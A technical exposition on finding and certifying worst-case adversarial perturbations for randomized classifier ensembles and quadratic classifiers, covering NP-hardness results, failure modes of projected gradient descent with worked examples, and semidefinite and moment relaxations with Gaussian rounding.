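Perdomo and Singer prove that the problem is NP-complete when the number of classifiers can grow. They reduce from Subset Sum, the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to exactly a target $B$. The reduction places the clean input at the origin with label −1 and creates one classifier per number. Classifier $i$ looks only at coordinate $i$, errs when that coordinate is positive, and has the $i$-th number as its probability. For the numbers 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a perturbation with signs $(+,-,+)$ gives an error probability of 0.7. Perturbations can have any sign pattern at any radius, so one with error probability exactly $B$ exists if and only if some subset sums to $B$.

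But an adversary wants the highest error probability, not a particular one. In this construction, raising every coordinate fools every classifier, so the highest is easy to reach. The proof therefore leaves open whether the worst attack is hard to find in general.

Meunier and colleagues argue that finding the maximum is NP-hard. They put the clean input at the origin with label +1 and let the defender choose with equal probability among linear classifiers with weights $\theta_k$ and no constant term. Classifier $k$ errs when $\theta_k^\top z < 0$, so the adversary needs the perturbation $z$ that makes as many of these products negative as possible. Treating the $\theta_k$ as data points and $z$ as a weight vector turns this into the problem of training a linear classifier with the fewest mistakes, which is NP-hard. The printed argument also counts a score of exactly zero as an error, so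 the zero perturbation would fool every classifier. The strict inequality used here avoids that.

*Lattice Climber Attack* (Gnecco Heredia, Negrevergne and Chevaleyre, 2025) states the version of the result most relevant to an attacker. For equal probabilities and any $\ell_p$ norm with $p > 1$, at some radii it is NP-hard to decide whether some perturbation achieves an error probability of at least $\beta$. These results all concern the hardest instances, and many actual sets of classifiers may be much easier.

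### PGD on a convex substitute

Perdomo and Singer replace the step function with a sum of reverse hinge losses, which PGD then minimises:

$$F(z) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \max\{0, m_i(z)\}.$$

Each term is zero when its classifier's margin is zero or negative, and otherwise grows with the margin. $F$ is convex, and with weights scaled to length 1, PGD comes within $\delta$ of the minimum of $F$ after about $\varepsilon^2/\delta^2$ steps. If some permitted perturbation fools every classifier, the minimum is zero and PGD approaches it. PGD has no such guarantee with the ordinary hinge loss, as Gnecco Heredia and colleagues point out, because the attacker would have to maximise a convex function.

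The guarantee is of little use when no perturbation fools every classifier. Suppose two equally likely classifiers have margins $0.9 - z_1$ and $0.9 - z_2$, and $z$ must stay in the $\ell_2$ ball of radius 1. The perturbation $(1, 0)$ fools the first classifier, which gives an error probability of one half. But $F$ is lowest at $(0.71, 0.71)$, where both margins are 0.19 and neither classifier errs. PGD converges there from every starting point. Maximising the average logistic loss leads to the same perturbation.

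The minimum of $F$ still gives an upper bound on the error probability. Perdomo and Singer divide each term by the largest value it takes in the ball, here 1.9, to keep the losses between 0 and 1. Each scaled term is then at most 1, and it is zero whenever its classifier errs, so the error probability can't exceed one minus the minimum of the scaled $F$. In the example, this bound is 0.90. Since the error probability can only be 0, ½ or 1, no perturbation fools both classifiers, and $(1, 0)$ is optimal.

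Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, prove that PGD on the average logistic loss can miss an attack that exists. Their counterexample has two opposed classifiers with margins $b + w^\top z$ and $b - w^\top z$. PGD never moves from a starting point with $w^\top z = 0$, because the two gradients cancel there. Yet for the $\ell_2$ norm, the radius is twice what is needed to fool either classifier. A random start would fix this case, because the average loss rises in both directions away from $w^\top z = 0$, but it would not fix the example with margins $0.9 - z_1$ and $0.9 - z_2$.

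Changing how PGD averages over the classifiers doesn't fix this either. It can average their losses, or average their predicted probabilities before computing the loss. The second variant is stronger, according to *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023). But both gradients are positive combinations of the individual classifiers' gradients, so both attacks search for a perturbation that fools all the classifiers together.

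Gnecco Heredia and colleagues instead run PGD on a growing pool of classifiers. They add one classifier at a time, minimise the reverse hinge loss over the pool, and keep the new classifier only if a single perturbation fools the whole pool. In the two-classifier example, the method fools the first classifier, cannot add the second, and returns a successful attack. With suitable PGD settings, no remaining classifier can be added to the final pool, but a different pool might give a higher error probability. For example, if three classifiers are equally likely and the adversary can fool either the first alone or the other two together, starting with the first gives an error probability of one third instead of two thirds. Trying several random orders helps find a better pool.

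### What PGD missed on handwritten digits

Perdomo and Singer tested their attacks on images of handwritten digits. They trained five linear classifiers to tell 0 from 1, and five more to separate 0, 1 and 2. Each classifier used only a random quarter of the pixels, which made the decision boundaries differ, but all were more than 97% accurate on clean images. The attacks used 100 images that every classifier classified correctly, with $\ell_2$ radii of 2.3 and 1.3.

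The experiment also allowed the adversary to randomise. In each of 30 rounds, the method computes a perturbation, then raises the weight of the classifiers that still labelled the image correctly. The final attack picks one of the 30 perturbations at random. In the table, "mean" is the average accuracy of the five classifiers under attack, and "best" is the accuracy of the most accurate classifier on each image, averaged over images.

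| Attack | 0 or 1: mean | 0 or 1: best | 0, 1 or 2: mean | 0, 1 or 2: best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula, on the best single target | 80% | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Formula, on the averaged classifier | 33.8% | 65% | 31.4% | 55% |
| Exact search, one perturbation | 12.8% | 34% | 12% | 30% |
| PGD, 30 rounds | 29.7% | 42% | 34.6% | 52% |
| Exact search, 30 rounds | 13.6% | 15% | 13.4% | 16.8% |

An attack on one classifier did not affect the other four, which explains the 80%. On the three-digit task, the "best" figure for this attack stayed at or above 99% even when the radius increased from 1.3 to 40.

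The last two rows differ only in how they compute each perturbation. PGD left more than twice as many correct answers as exact search, so an evaluation using PGD would have overstated mean accuracy by 16 points on one task and 21 on the other. On three digits, PGD did slightly worse on average than the formula applied to the averaged classifier. Perdomo and Singer chose radii between the smallest and largest margins, so for some images there may have been no perturbation that fooled all five classifiers. In those cases, PGD's guarantee doesn't cover the worst attack. The number of steps may also have mattered. Each run had 40 steps, and at radius 2.3 the theorem for plain gradient steps guarantees only that the result is within about 0.36 of the minimum of $F$.

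### A classifier on products of inputs

A single classifier is enough to make the problem non-convex if its features are products. Take three inputs, the features $x_1x_2$, $x_2x_3$ and $x_1x_3$ with weight 1 each, and a constant $m$. The clean input is the origin with label +1, and each coordinate may move by at most 1. The margin after a perturbation is $m + z_1z_2 + z_2z_3 + z_1z_3$, so

$$a(z) = -(z_1z_2 + z_2z_3 + z_1z_3).$$

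The attack value is linear in each coordinate when the other two are fixed, so its maximum occurs at a corner of the cube. At $(1,1,1)$ and $(-1,-1,-1)$ the value is −3. At the other six corners, such as $(1,1,-1)$, two pairs of coordinates have opposite signs and one pair agrees, which gives the true maximum of 1.

Each corner splits the inputs into two groups, and the attack value is the number of pairs the split separates minus the number it keeps together. With more inputs and an arbitrary list of pairs, finding the best corner is the maximum cut problem, which is NP-hard.

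PGD needs the gradient,

$$\nabla a(z) = -(z_2+z_3,\; z_1+z_3,\; z_1+z_2).$$

The gradient is zero at the clean input, so PGD stays there and returns an attack value of 0. If $m = 0.5$, the classifier looks safe, although the perturbation $(1,1,-1)$ lowers its margin to −0.5. The origin is a saddle point rather than a local maximum, because the attack value falls along $(1,1,1)$ but rises in every direction perpendicular to it.

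A random start avoids this. Here is a run with signed steps of size 0.25 from $(0.5, -0.2, 0.1)$:

| Step | $z$ | Attack value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.5, −0.2, 0.1) | 0.07 |
| 1 | (0.75, −0.45, −0.15) | 0.38 |
| 2 | (1, −0.7, −0.4) | 0.82 |
| 3 | (1, −0.95, −0.65) | 0.98 |
| 4 | (1, −1, −0.9) | 1 |

With $m = 0.5$, the attack succeeds at step 2. The run ends on an edge of the cube, not at a corner, because the third coordinate has no effect once the other two are 1 and −1. Six edges share the maximum value, so successful restarts usually end at different perturbations and should be compared by their values.

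### Choosing the steps

Signed steps can fail on this example even from a random start. At $(0.3, 0.2, 0.1)$, all three gradient entries are negative, so a step of size 1 leads to $(-0.7, -0.8, -0.9)$. All three entries are positive there, so the next step returns to the starting point. The attack value alternates between −0.11 and −1.91 forever.

The cause is that a signed step moves all three coordinates by the same amount when their gradients agree in sign, so the differences between them don't change. PGD makes progress only once it lands on a point where the signs differ, and a large step can jump over all such points. For a starting point drawn uniformly from the cube, the chance of getting trapped is $\alpha^2 - \alpha^3/2$ at each of these step sizes $\alpha$:

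| Step size | Starts that never reach 1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 19% |
| 0.25 | 5.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.95% |

These small failure rates compound as the number of inputs grows. If a classifier has 150 inputs that form 50 separate copies of the example, a start finds the worst case only if it succeeds on every copy. Only 6% of starts do so with steps of 0.25, compared with 62% with steps of 0.1.

Plain gradient steps don't have this problem. With any step size below 1, they reach the maximum from every start except those with $z_1 = z_2 = z_3$. However, they can be very slow near the origin. From $(10^{-6}, -10^{-6}, 0)$ with $\alpha = 0.1$, each step multiplies the first two coordinates by 1.1. After 100 steps the attack value is only 0.0002, and someone who stopped there would probably conclude that the run had converged, but the value reaches 1 at step 145.

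If the gradient is divided by its length, the same run takes 15 steps of length 0.1. Perdomo and Singer used such normalised steps, each of length $1.25\varepsilon/T$ for $T$ steps. They also tried unnormalised steps with a small fixed step size and more iterations, and found little difference. Their normalised steps can move a point by at most $1.25\varepsilon$ in total, which is enough to get from the center of the ball to its edge, but a random start may need up to $2\varepsilon$.

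### Restarts and signs of failure

For a problem like the example, the attacker can reasonably draw a few dozen random starting points from the perturbation set and take projected gradient steps from each to increase the attack value. A reasonable initial step size is about a quarter of the radius, and the attacker halves it whenever the value stops rising. Each run should have enough steps to cross the whole ball. The attacker keeps the point with the highest attack value from all runs.

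If no feature multiplies an input by itself, the attack value is linear in each coordinate. A finishing step that takes little computation can then move each coordinate in turn to the more harmful end of its range. From the trapped start $(0.3, 0.2, 0.1)$, this step sets the first coordinate to −1 and the second to 1, which already gives the maximum value.

The record of the runs often shows that something has gone wrong:

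| What the runs show | Case in the example | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The gradient is zero at the start | Clean input, value stays at 0 | Random starts |
| The value alternates | Signed steps of size 1 from (0.3, 0.2, 0.1) | Smaller steps |
| More steps raise the value | 0.0002 at step 100, 1 at step 145 | Longer runs or normalised steps |
| Restarts end at different values | With signed steps of size 1, half reach 1 and half end in a cycle at or below 0 | More restarts, smaller steps |

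Even if none of these signs appears and all restarts agree, the search may have missed a better attack. If a fraction $q$ of starting points leads to that attack, $R$ independent restarts all miss it with probability $(1-q)^R$. For $q = 5\%$ and 20 restarts, this probability is 36%. Even with the 100,000 restarts that Mądry and colleagues used, there would be a 37% chance of missing an attack reached from only one starting point in 100,000. Nobody knows $q$ in advance, and it can shrink quickly as the number of inputs grows.

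Restarts don't help if PGD is maximizing the wrong quantity. In the two-classifier example with margins $0.9 - z_1$ and $0.9 - z_2$, every run reaches the same perturbation, which fools neither classifier. Dbouk and Shanbhag found a similar failure with a random choice between two neural networks. Accuracy was 61.1% under PGD and 63.0% under PGD with ten random restarts, even though the restarts found higher average losses. An attack that targeted the networks one at a time reduced accuracy to 40.7%.

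The best check is to compare the result with a known optimum, when one is available. Croce and Hein (2018) made this comparison for two small networks in *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks* and found that even the better gradient-based attacks were near the optimum on only about 70% of images.

In the three-input example, checking all eight corners gives the optimum. The best attack value PGD finds is 1, which leaves a margin of 0.25 if $m = 1.25$. The PGD restarts can't rule out an attack value above 1.25, but checking every corner does, so the classifier is safe in this case. With 100 inputs there would be $2^{100}$ corners, far too many to check, so a proof of safety would need an upper bound that doesn't depend on enumerating them.

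## Computing a semidefinite upper bound

A semidefinite relaxation gives an upper bound on a quadratic attack value without checking each corner of the ball. In the three-input example, the bound is 1.5 and the true worst case is 1. The relaxation therefore proves the classifier safe when its constant $m$ is at least 1.5, but can't prove it safe when $m = 1.25$, even though it is.

### Two ways to write the relaxation

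Let the attack value be $a(z) = c^\top z + z^\top A z$ with a symmetric matrix $A$, and let each of $n$ coordinates change by at most $\varepsilon$. The lifted problem, with $Z_{ij}$ in place of each product $z_iz_j$, is

$$U = \max_{z,\,Z} \; c^\top z + \mathrm{Tr}(AZ) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \begin{bmatrix} 1 & z^\top \\ z & Z \end{bmatrix} \succeq 0, \quad Z_{ii} \le \varepsilon^2 .$$

Awasthi and colleagues write the same program with vectors. A matrix is positive semidefinite exactly when its entries are the inner products of some list of vectors $u_0, u_1, \dots, u_n$, so an equivalent problem is

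$$U = \max \; \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\langle u_i, u_j\rangle + \sum_i c_i \langle u_i, u_0\rangle \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert u_0\rVert = 1, \;\; \lVert u_i\rVert \le \varepsilon .$$

An actual perturbation corresponds to vectors that all lie on one line, $u_i = z_iu_0$, but the relaxation also allows vectors that don't.

In the running example, $a(z) = -(z_1z_2 + z_2z_3 + z_1z_3)$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, so the adversary wants the three vectors to point away from each other. On a line, at least two of three unit vectors must point the same way, and the true maximum is therefore 1. In a plane, three unit vectors can sit at 120° to each other, so each pair has inner product $-\tfrac12$ and the relaxed attack value is 1.5.

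### Proving the bound of 1.5

No other choice of vectors does better, because the squared length of $u_1+u_2+u_3$ can't be negative. The same argument, written for the perturbation itself, is an identity that anyone can check by expanding it:

$$z_1z_2 + z_2z_3 + z_1z_3 + \tfrac32 \;=\; \tfrac12(z_1+z_2+z_3)^2 + \tfrac12\sum_{i=1}^{3}(1 - z_i^2).$$

Inside the cube, every term on the right is at least zero. The sum of products is therefore at least $-\tfrac32$, and the margin is at least $m - \tfrac32$. A perturbation with attack value 1.5 would need three coordinates that are each 1 or −1 and add up to zero. This is impossible, so the bound is loose.

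The looseness also shrinks the certified radius. For a ball of radius $\varepsilon$, the bound and the true worst case both scale with $\varepsilon^2$. At $m = 1.25$, the relaxation certifies the classifier up to radius $\sqrt{1.25/1.5} = 0.913$, while the first error appears just beyond radius $\sqrt{1.25} = 1.118$.

More inputs do not necessarily make the ratio worse. If one classifier contains 50 separate copies of the example, the bound is 75 and the true maximum is 50, so the ratio is still 1.5.

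The ratio also depends on whether the adversary is trying to raise or lower the score. If the true label were −1, the adversary would try to raise it, and the attack value would be $z_1z_2 + z_2z_3 + z_1z_3$. Its maximum over the cube is 3, at $(1,1,1)$, and the relaxation also gives 3 because the inner product of two unit vectors is at most 1. For these weights, the bound is therefore loose only against attacks that lower the score.

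The identity has a general form, which comes from the dual program. Choose multipliers $\lambda_i \ge 0$ and a number $t$ so that the matrix

$$D = \begin{bmatrix} t & -c^\top/2 \\ -c/2 & \mathrm{diag}(\lambda) - A \end{bmatrix}$$

is positive semidefinite. Then $U = t + \varepsilon^2\sum_i\lambda_i$ is a valid upper bound, because

$$U - a(z) \;=\; \begin{bmatrix} 1 \\ z\end{bmatrix}^\top D \begin{bmatrix} 1 \\ z\end{bmatrix} + \sum_i \lambda_i(\varepsilon^2 - z_i^2),$$

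and both parts are non-negative for every permitted $z$. The example uses $t = 0$ and $\lambda_i = \tfrac12$.

Checking such a certificate requires only the smallest eigenvalue of $D$. This check matters in practice because solvers stop slightly short of the optimum. If a solver returns $\lambda_i = 0.49$ in the example, the bound would be 1.47, but $D$ has an eigenvalue of −0.01, so these multipliers do not prove that bound. Adding 0.01 to each multiplier removes the negative eigenvalue and restores the bound of 1.5. In general, if the smallest eigenvalue is $-s$, adding $s$ to $t$ and to every multiplier makes the certificate valid and raises the bound by $s(1 + n\varepsilon^2)$.

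The computation needed to solve the semidefinite program is a practical obstacle. A reviewer of the paper by Awasthi and colleagues called it the main bottleneck and suggested Burer–Monteiro methods, which search directly over vectors $u_i$ with few coordinates. That search is not convex, so its result still needs a matrix $D$ to count as a certificate.

### Exactness on a Euclidean ball

If the perturbation is limited to an $\ell_2$ ball of radius $r$ instead of a cube, the relaxation's optimum equals the true worst case whenever the attack value is a quadratic function of the perturbation.

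The reason is a classical result called the S-lemma. It applies to two quadratic functions $p$ and $q$, where $q$ is positive at some point. If $p(z) \ge 0$ at every point where $q(z) \ge 0$, then some number $\lambda \ge 0$ makes $p(z) - \lambda q(z) \ge 0$ for *all* $z$. Put $p(z) = a^\star - a(z)$ and $q(z) = r^2 - \lVert z\rVert_2^2$. By the definition of $a^\star$, $p$ is non-negative on the ball, so the lemma supplies a multiplier with

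$$a^\star - a(z) \;=\; \lambda\,(r^2 - \lVert z\rVert_2^2) + (\text{a quadratic that is never negative}).$$

This is a certificate of the kind above with a single multiplier, and it proves a bound of exactly $a^\star$. The lemma need not hold when there are several quadratic constraints, as there are for the cube.

The identity for the running example has this form, because $\tfrac12\sum_i(1 - z_i^2) = \tfrac12(3 - \lVert z\rVert_2^2)$. It therefore proves that the attack value is at most 1.5 on the $\ell_2$ ball of radius $\sqrt3$, which contains the cube and touches it at its corners. The bound is exact for an adversary who can use any perturbation in this ball, because $(\sqrt{1.5}, -\sqrt{1.5}, 0) \approx (1.22, -1.22, 0)$ has length $\sqrt3$ and attack value 1.5.

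For any box, a certificate with multipliers $\lambda_i$ holds throughout the ellipsoid $\sum_i\lambda_iz_i^2 \le \varepsilon^2\sum_i\lambda_i$, which contains the box. By the S-lemma, the best certificate for that ellipsoid gives a bound equal to the true worst case over it. The semidefinite bound is therefore the true worst case over an ellipsoid chosen to make that worst case as small as possible.

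In the running example, symmetry makes the best ellipsoid a ball. If the only feature is instead the product $x_1x_2$, with weight 2, the attack value is $-2z_1z_2$ and the best choice is the cylinder $z_1^2 + z_2^2 \le 2$. This gives a bound of 2, which equals the true maximum over the cube, while the ball of radius $\sqrt3$ would give 3.

### Rounding the vectors to a perturbation

The relaxed solution also helps with the search for an attack. Awasthi and colleagues turn the vectors into numbers with Gaussian rounding, which has three steps:

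1. Split each $u_i$ into a part along $u_0$, whose signed length is $z_i = \langle u_i, u_0\rangle$, and a perpendicular part $u_i^\perp$.
2. Draw a random vector $g$ whose entries are independent standard normal numbers.
3. Set $\hat z_i = z_i + \langle u_i^\perp, g\rangle$.

The result is a normal random vector with mean $z$ and covariance matrix $Z - zz^\top$. Its average attack value is exactly $U$. To prove this, note first that $\langle u_i^\perp, g\rangle$ has mean zero, so $\mathbb{E}[\hat z_i] = z_i$. For a product, the cross terms vanish for the same reason, and what remains is

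$$\mathbb{E}[\hat z_i\hat z_j] = z_iz_j + \mathbb{E}\big[\langle u_i^\perp, g\rangle\langle u_j^\perp, g\rangle\big] = z_iz_j + \langle u_i^\perp, u_j^\perp\rangle = \langle u_i, u_j\rangle .$$

The attack value is a weighted sum of the $\hat z_i$ and their pairwise products. Taking averages term by term gives

$$\mathbb{E}[a(\hat z)] = \sum_{i,j}A_{ij}\langle u_i,u_j\rangle + \sum_i c_i\langle u_i,u_0\rangle = U \ge a^\star .$$

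So the random perturbation is, on average, at least as damaging as the worst permitted one, which is possible because $\hat z$ can fall outside the box.

In the running example, if $u_0$ is perpendicular to the plane of the other three vectors, the three rounded coordinates always add up to zero, so $a(\hat z) = \tfrac12\lVert\hat z\rVert_2^2$. This attack value follows an exponential distribution with mean 1.5, so about 37% of draws reach 1.5 and 43% exceed 1.25. The draw $(1.4, -1.1, -0.3)$, for example, has attack value 1.63. It makes the classifier with $m = 1.25$ err, but two of its coordinates are outside the cube. Replacing each coordinate with its sign gives $(1, -1, -1)$, which is the best permitted attack, with value 1.

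Rounding also handles linear terms. Fixing $z_1 = 1$ in the running example gives the attack value $-(z_2 + z_3 + z_2z_3)$, which is the two-input example used to introduce relaxations. Its relaxed optimum has mean $(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac12)$, and rounding gives $(-\tfrac12 + h, -\tfrac12 - h)$, where $h$ is normal with variance $\tfrac34$. The attack value is then $\tfrac34 + h^2$, which averages 1.5. When $h$ is one standard deviation from zero, rounding gives $(0.37, -1.37)$ or $(-1.37, 0.37)$, the two perturbations that were averaged to form the relaxed optimum.

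### An attack in a larger ball, or a certificate

For classifiers of degree two, the relaxation and its rounding supply the optimisation routine that Awasthi and colleagues need to avoid the "undecided" verdict. With probability as close to 1 as desired, their polynomial-time algorithm does at least one of two things:

- find an adversarial example whose coordinates change by at most $C\delta\sqrt{\log n}$, where $C$ is a fixed constant; or
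- certify that no adversarial example exists within radius $\delta$.

The radius $\delta$ corresponds to $\varepsilon$ above. The algorithm first solves the relaxation. If the relaxation gives no certificate, the algorithm rounds the solution several times and keeps the best draw.

The expectation step shows only that a draw is damaging enough on average. The attack value could still be slightly below $U$ in nearly every draw and enormous once in a million. This can't happen because a low-degree polynomial of normal variables is known to reach its mean with at least some constant probability, whatever the number of variables. That probability is 37% in the first worked example and 32% in the second.

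The size of a draw is easier to bound. Each coordinate has a mean of at most $\delta$ in absolute value and a standard deviation of at most $\delta$. The chance that its random part exceeds $\delta\sqrt{6\ln n}$ is at most $2/n^3$, so the chance that this happens in any of the $n$ coordinates is at most $2/n^2$. For large $n$ this is much smaller than the constant probability of reaching the mean, so the probability that a single draw reaches the mean and stays within this bound doesn't shrink as $n$ grows. Repeating the draw makes failure unlikely. In the three-input example, the chance that at least one of ten draws reaches 1.5 is 99%.

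The factor $\sqrt{\log n}$ grows slowly but isn't negligible. For a 784-pixel image, if the pixel changes were independent with mean zero and standard deviation $\delta$, the largest would typically be about $3.3\delta$. To keep the attack within the original limit, one can run the relaxation with a smaller radius, as Awasthi and colleagues did in their experiments with neural networks on handwritten digits. The resulting certificate covers only that smaller radius.

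In the theorem as stated, any change in the predicted label counts as an adversarial example. A reviewer objected that such a change may correct a wrong clean prediction. To address such confusion, the published paper notes that the guarantees also hold when an adversarial example is defined as an input whose predicted label differs from the true label, which is the definition used for the margin here.

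The proof requires the classifier to be quadratic. The rounded vector matches the relaxation's averages of single coordinates and of products of two coordinates, and a quadratic's average depends only on these. If the classifier includes products of three inputs, its average also depends on the averages of those products, which the matrix $Z$ doesn't contain.

### Guarantees on the radius and on the value

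Approximation algorithms usually guarantee a permitted $z$ whose value satisfies $a(z) \ge a^\star/\rho$ for some factor $\rho$. The theorem above instead guarantees a $\hat z$ with $a(\hat z) \ge a^\star$, but $\hat z$ may lie in a ball with $\gamma$ times the permitted radius.

The difference matters for an attack because the classifier's constant sets the threshold for changing the label. Suppose the worst attack value is 2 and the clean margin is 1.5, so an attack exists. An algorithm with $\rho = 2$ may return a perturbation of value 1, which doesn't change the label or show whether a better perturbation exists. An algorithm with a radius guarantee returns a perturbation that changes the label but may not be permitted.

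If the attack value contains only products of two coordinates, the guarantees on the radius and on the value are equivalent. Dividing a perturbation by $\gamma$ divides its attack value by $\gamma^2$, so a radius factor of $\gamma$ corresponds to a value factor of $\gamma^2$. The theorem's radius factor of $\sqrt{\log n}$ therefore becomes a value factor of order $\log n$.

This correspondence fails when the objective has linear terms. For example, with one input, $a(z) = z^2 - z$ and $|z| \le 1$, the worst permitted perturbation is $z = -1$, with value 2. The point $z = 2$ also has value 2 and meets a radius guarantee with $\gamma = 2$. But halving it to satisfy $|z| \le 1$ gives $z = 1$, whose attack value is 0.

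### How loose the bound can be

The integrality gap is the ratio of the relaxation's optimum to the true optimum, and it is 1.5 in the running example. When the attack value contains only products of different coordinates, the rounding argument shows that the gap is at most of order $\log n$, because dividing a good draw by $C\sqrt{\log n}$ gives a permitted perturbation with value at least $U/(C^2\log n)$.

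This limit can't be improved much for this relaxation. Awasthi and colleagues cite published integrality gap constructions as evidence that a factor of order $\log n$ may be the best any polynomial-time algorithm can achieve. But an integrality gap concerns only one relaxation, so a different algorithm might still do better.

Maximising a sum of products $a_{ij}x_ix_j$ over corners is known in this literature as quadratic programming. The best known polynomial-time algorithms come within a factor of order $\log n$ of the optimum. In 2005, Arora, Berger and colleagues proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can come within a factor of $\log^c n$, for some constant $c > 0$, unless every problem in NP can be solved in quasi-polynomial time, such as $n^{\log n}$, which is only slightly slower than polynomial. In terms of the radius, their result rules out a factor of order $\log^{c/2} n$, while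 the theorem achieves $\log^{1/2} n$. The constant $c$ is unspecified, so the gap between these factors may be large.

Awasthi and colleagues use the same hardness result to show that training a robust degree-two classifier is also intractable below a related factor.

### What the Unique Games proof changes

Many other hardness results for problems of this type used to depend on the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture concerns a labelling problem on a graph, which *Optimal Algorithms and Hardness for Max-Cut in Bounded Degree Graphs* (2026) defines as follows. Each vertex receives one of $R$ labels, and each edge has a rule that matches every label at one end with exactly one label at the other. The aim is to satisfy as many rules as possible.

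The conjecture is that for any fixed thresholds, such as 99% and 1%, there is a number of labels for which it is NP-hard to distinguish graphs where some labelling satisfies 99% of the rules from graphs where no labelling satisfies more than 1%. *On the recent proof of the 2-to-2 conjecture* (Windows on Theory, 2018) explains that researchers had by then proved this with an upper threshold just below one half.

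On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a proof of the full conjecture that one of its models had produced. The theorem is a polynomial-time reduction from 3SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, for fixed thresholds. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson described the proof in a post called "The Mathocalypse", which thezvi quotes in *New Math from OpenAI*. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) lists the theorem among the results with a formal version in the proof checker Lean.

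Theorems that assumed only the standard conjecture now hold if P ≠ NP. The largest group of these theorems covers problems of satisfying as many constraints as possible. *New series of proofs toward proving the Unique Games Conjecture* (2018) reported in advance that a proof would settle what the best efficient algorithm is for each of these problems.

One of them is maximum cut, the problem behind the running example. Goemans and Williamson's algorithm solves a semidefinite relaxation of the same form and rounds it to a split that separates at least 0.878 times the maximum number of pairs. Doing better in general is NP-hard.

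That factor doesn't apply directly to the attack value, which is the number of separated pairs minus the number kept together. With $E$ pairs in total, a corner with attack value $a$ separates $(E + a)/2$ of them. In the running example, the best corner separates 2 of 3 pairs and the relaxation's bound is 2.25, a ratio of 0.89. The same corner has an attack value of 1, and the corresponding bound is 1.5, a ratio of 0.67.

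The difference grows when the best split separates only slightly more than half of the pairs. If it separates 55%, the worst-case attack value is $0.1E$. A split that separates 0.878 times as many pairs separates 48.3% of them, which makes its attack value negative, so the adversary would do better to leave the input unchanged.

The hardness result carries over with a different constant. Suppose an efficient algorithm always found a corner with attack value at least $a^\star/\rho$. Since $a^\star$ lies between 0 and $E$, that corner would separate at least a fraction $\tfrac12(1 + 1/\rho)$ of the largest possible number of pairs. This fraction exceeds 0.878 for any fixed $\rho$ below 1.32. So if P is not equal to NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee the worst attack value within such a factor, even when all the weights are equal. This argument doesn't show that a factor of 1.32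 is achievable.

Some papers assume a variant of the conjecture. For example, the hardness theorem in *Optimal Algorithms and Hardness for Max-Cut in Bounded Degree Graphs* starts from graphs in which all vertices on the same side have the same number of edges. Such a result no longer needs to assume its variant only if that variant follows from the version that OpenAI's model proved.

The $\log^c n$ result is not in this group. It did not rely on the Unique Games Conjecture, and the new theorem doesn't remove the result's assumption about quasi-polynomial algorithms. With thresholds that stay fixed as the graph grows, the theorem naturally gives constant factors, not factors that grow with $n$.

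The assumption behind the $\log^c n$ result remains open despite another release from OpenAI a few weeks later. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* reported a proof that the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a different assumption about hard problems, is false. According to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*, the proof gives a subexponential-time algorithm for 3SAT. But subexponential time can still be far longer than quasi-polynomial time. For a million variables, $2^{n/\log_2 n}$ has an exponent of about 50,000, while $2^{(\log_2 n)^2}$ has one of about 400.

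### Random weights

These hardness results concern the worst possible classifiers. A classifier with random weights illustrates a more typical case. Suppose every pair of inputs has a product feature whose weight is an independent standard normal variable, and each input can move by at most 1 from the origin. For large $n$, the worst attack value is about $0.763\,n^{3/2}$. Physicists first derived this value for the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model of magnetic materials. The semidefinite bound is about $n^{3/2}$, so the ratio of the bound to the worst attack value stays near 1.31 instead of growing like $\log n$.

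A classifier whose constant lies between these two values is safe, but the relaxation can't certify it. *Nonlinear Random Matrices and Applications to the Sum of Squares Hierarchy* (Rajendran, 2022) proves a lower bound for this problem that also covers much larger convex relaxations, including ones that take subexponential time to solve.

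## Tightening the bound with higher moments

In the three-input example, the semidefinite relaxation reaches its bound of 1.5 by setting each of the products $z_1z_2$, $z_2z_3$ and $z_1z_3$ to $-\tfrac12$. No perturbation can produce these values, because the three products sum to at least $-1$ inside the cube. A moment relaxation adds variables for longer products and constrains them to be consistent with the shorter ones. This lowers the bound in the example to the true value of 1, which certifies the classifier with $m = 1.25$, but the relaxation's matrix grows very quickly with the number of inputs.

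### Building the relaxation

If the adversary picks the perturbation at random, the average attack value can't exceed $a^\star$. Always picking a worst-case perturbation reaches $a^\star$, so optimizing over distributions is equivalent to optimizing over perturbations. A moment relaxation keeps only some of the distribution's averages, called moments. We write $\tilde{\mathbb E}[z_1z_2]$ for the value that the solver gives to the average of $z_1z_2$, with a tilde because there may be no real distribution with these averages.

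The relaxation of order $\kappa$ takes five steps:

1. List all monomials of degree at most $\kappa$. For two inputs and $\kappa = 2$ they are $1, z_1, z_2, z_1^2, z_1z_2, z_2^2$.
2. Form the moment matrix $M_\kappa$, whose entry in row $u$ and column $v$ is $\tilde{\mathbb E}[uv]$. Entries with the same product share one variable.
3. Require $\tilde{\mathbb E}[1] = 1$ and $M_\kappa \succeq 0$. This means that $\tilde{\mathbb E}[q^2] \ge 0$ for every polynomial $q$ of degree at most $\kappa$.
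4. For each quadratic constraint $g(z) \ge 0$, require $\tilde{\mathbb E}[g\,q^2] \ge 0$ for every $q$ of degree at most $\kappa - 1$. This is again a semidefinite condition, on a localising matrix with entries $\tilde{\mathbb E}[g\,uv]$.
5. Maximise $\tilde{\mathbb E}[a(z)]$, which is linear in the moments.

At order 1, the moment matrix is the matrix $M$ of the ordinary semidefinite relaxation. Each localising matrix is a single number, because the only polynomials of degree 0 are constants, and the condition for $|z_i| \le \varepsilon$ is $\tilde{\mathbb E}[z_i^2] \le \varepsilon^2$. For quadratic problems, order 1 is therefore the relaxation of the previous section. *Semialgebraic Optimization for Lipschitz Constants of ReLU Networks* (Chen, Magron and colleagues, 2020) also notes this, and gives the example of minimising $x_1x_2$ over the unit disk, where order 1 is exact, with minimum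 $-\tfrac12$. The exactness follows from the S-lemma, because the disk is a single quadratic constraint.

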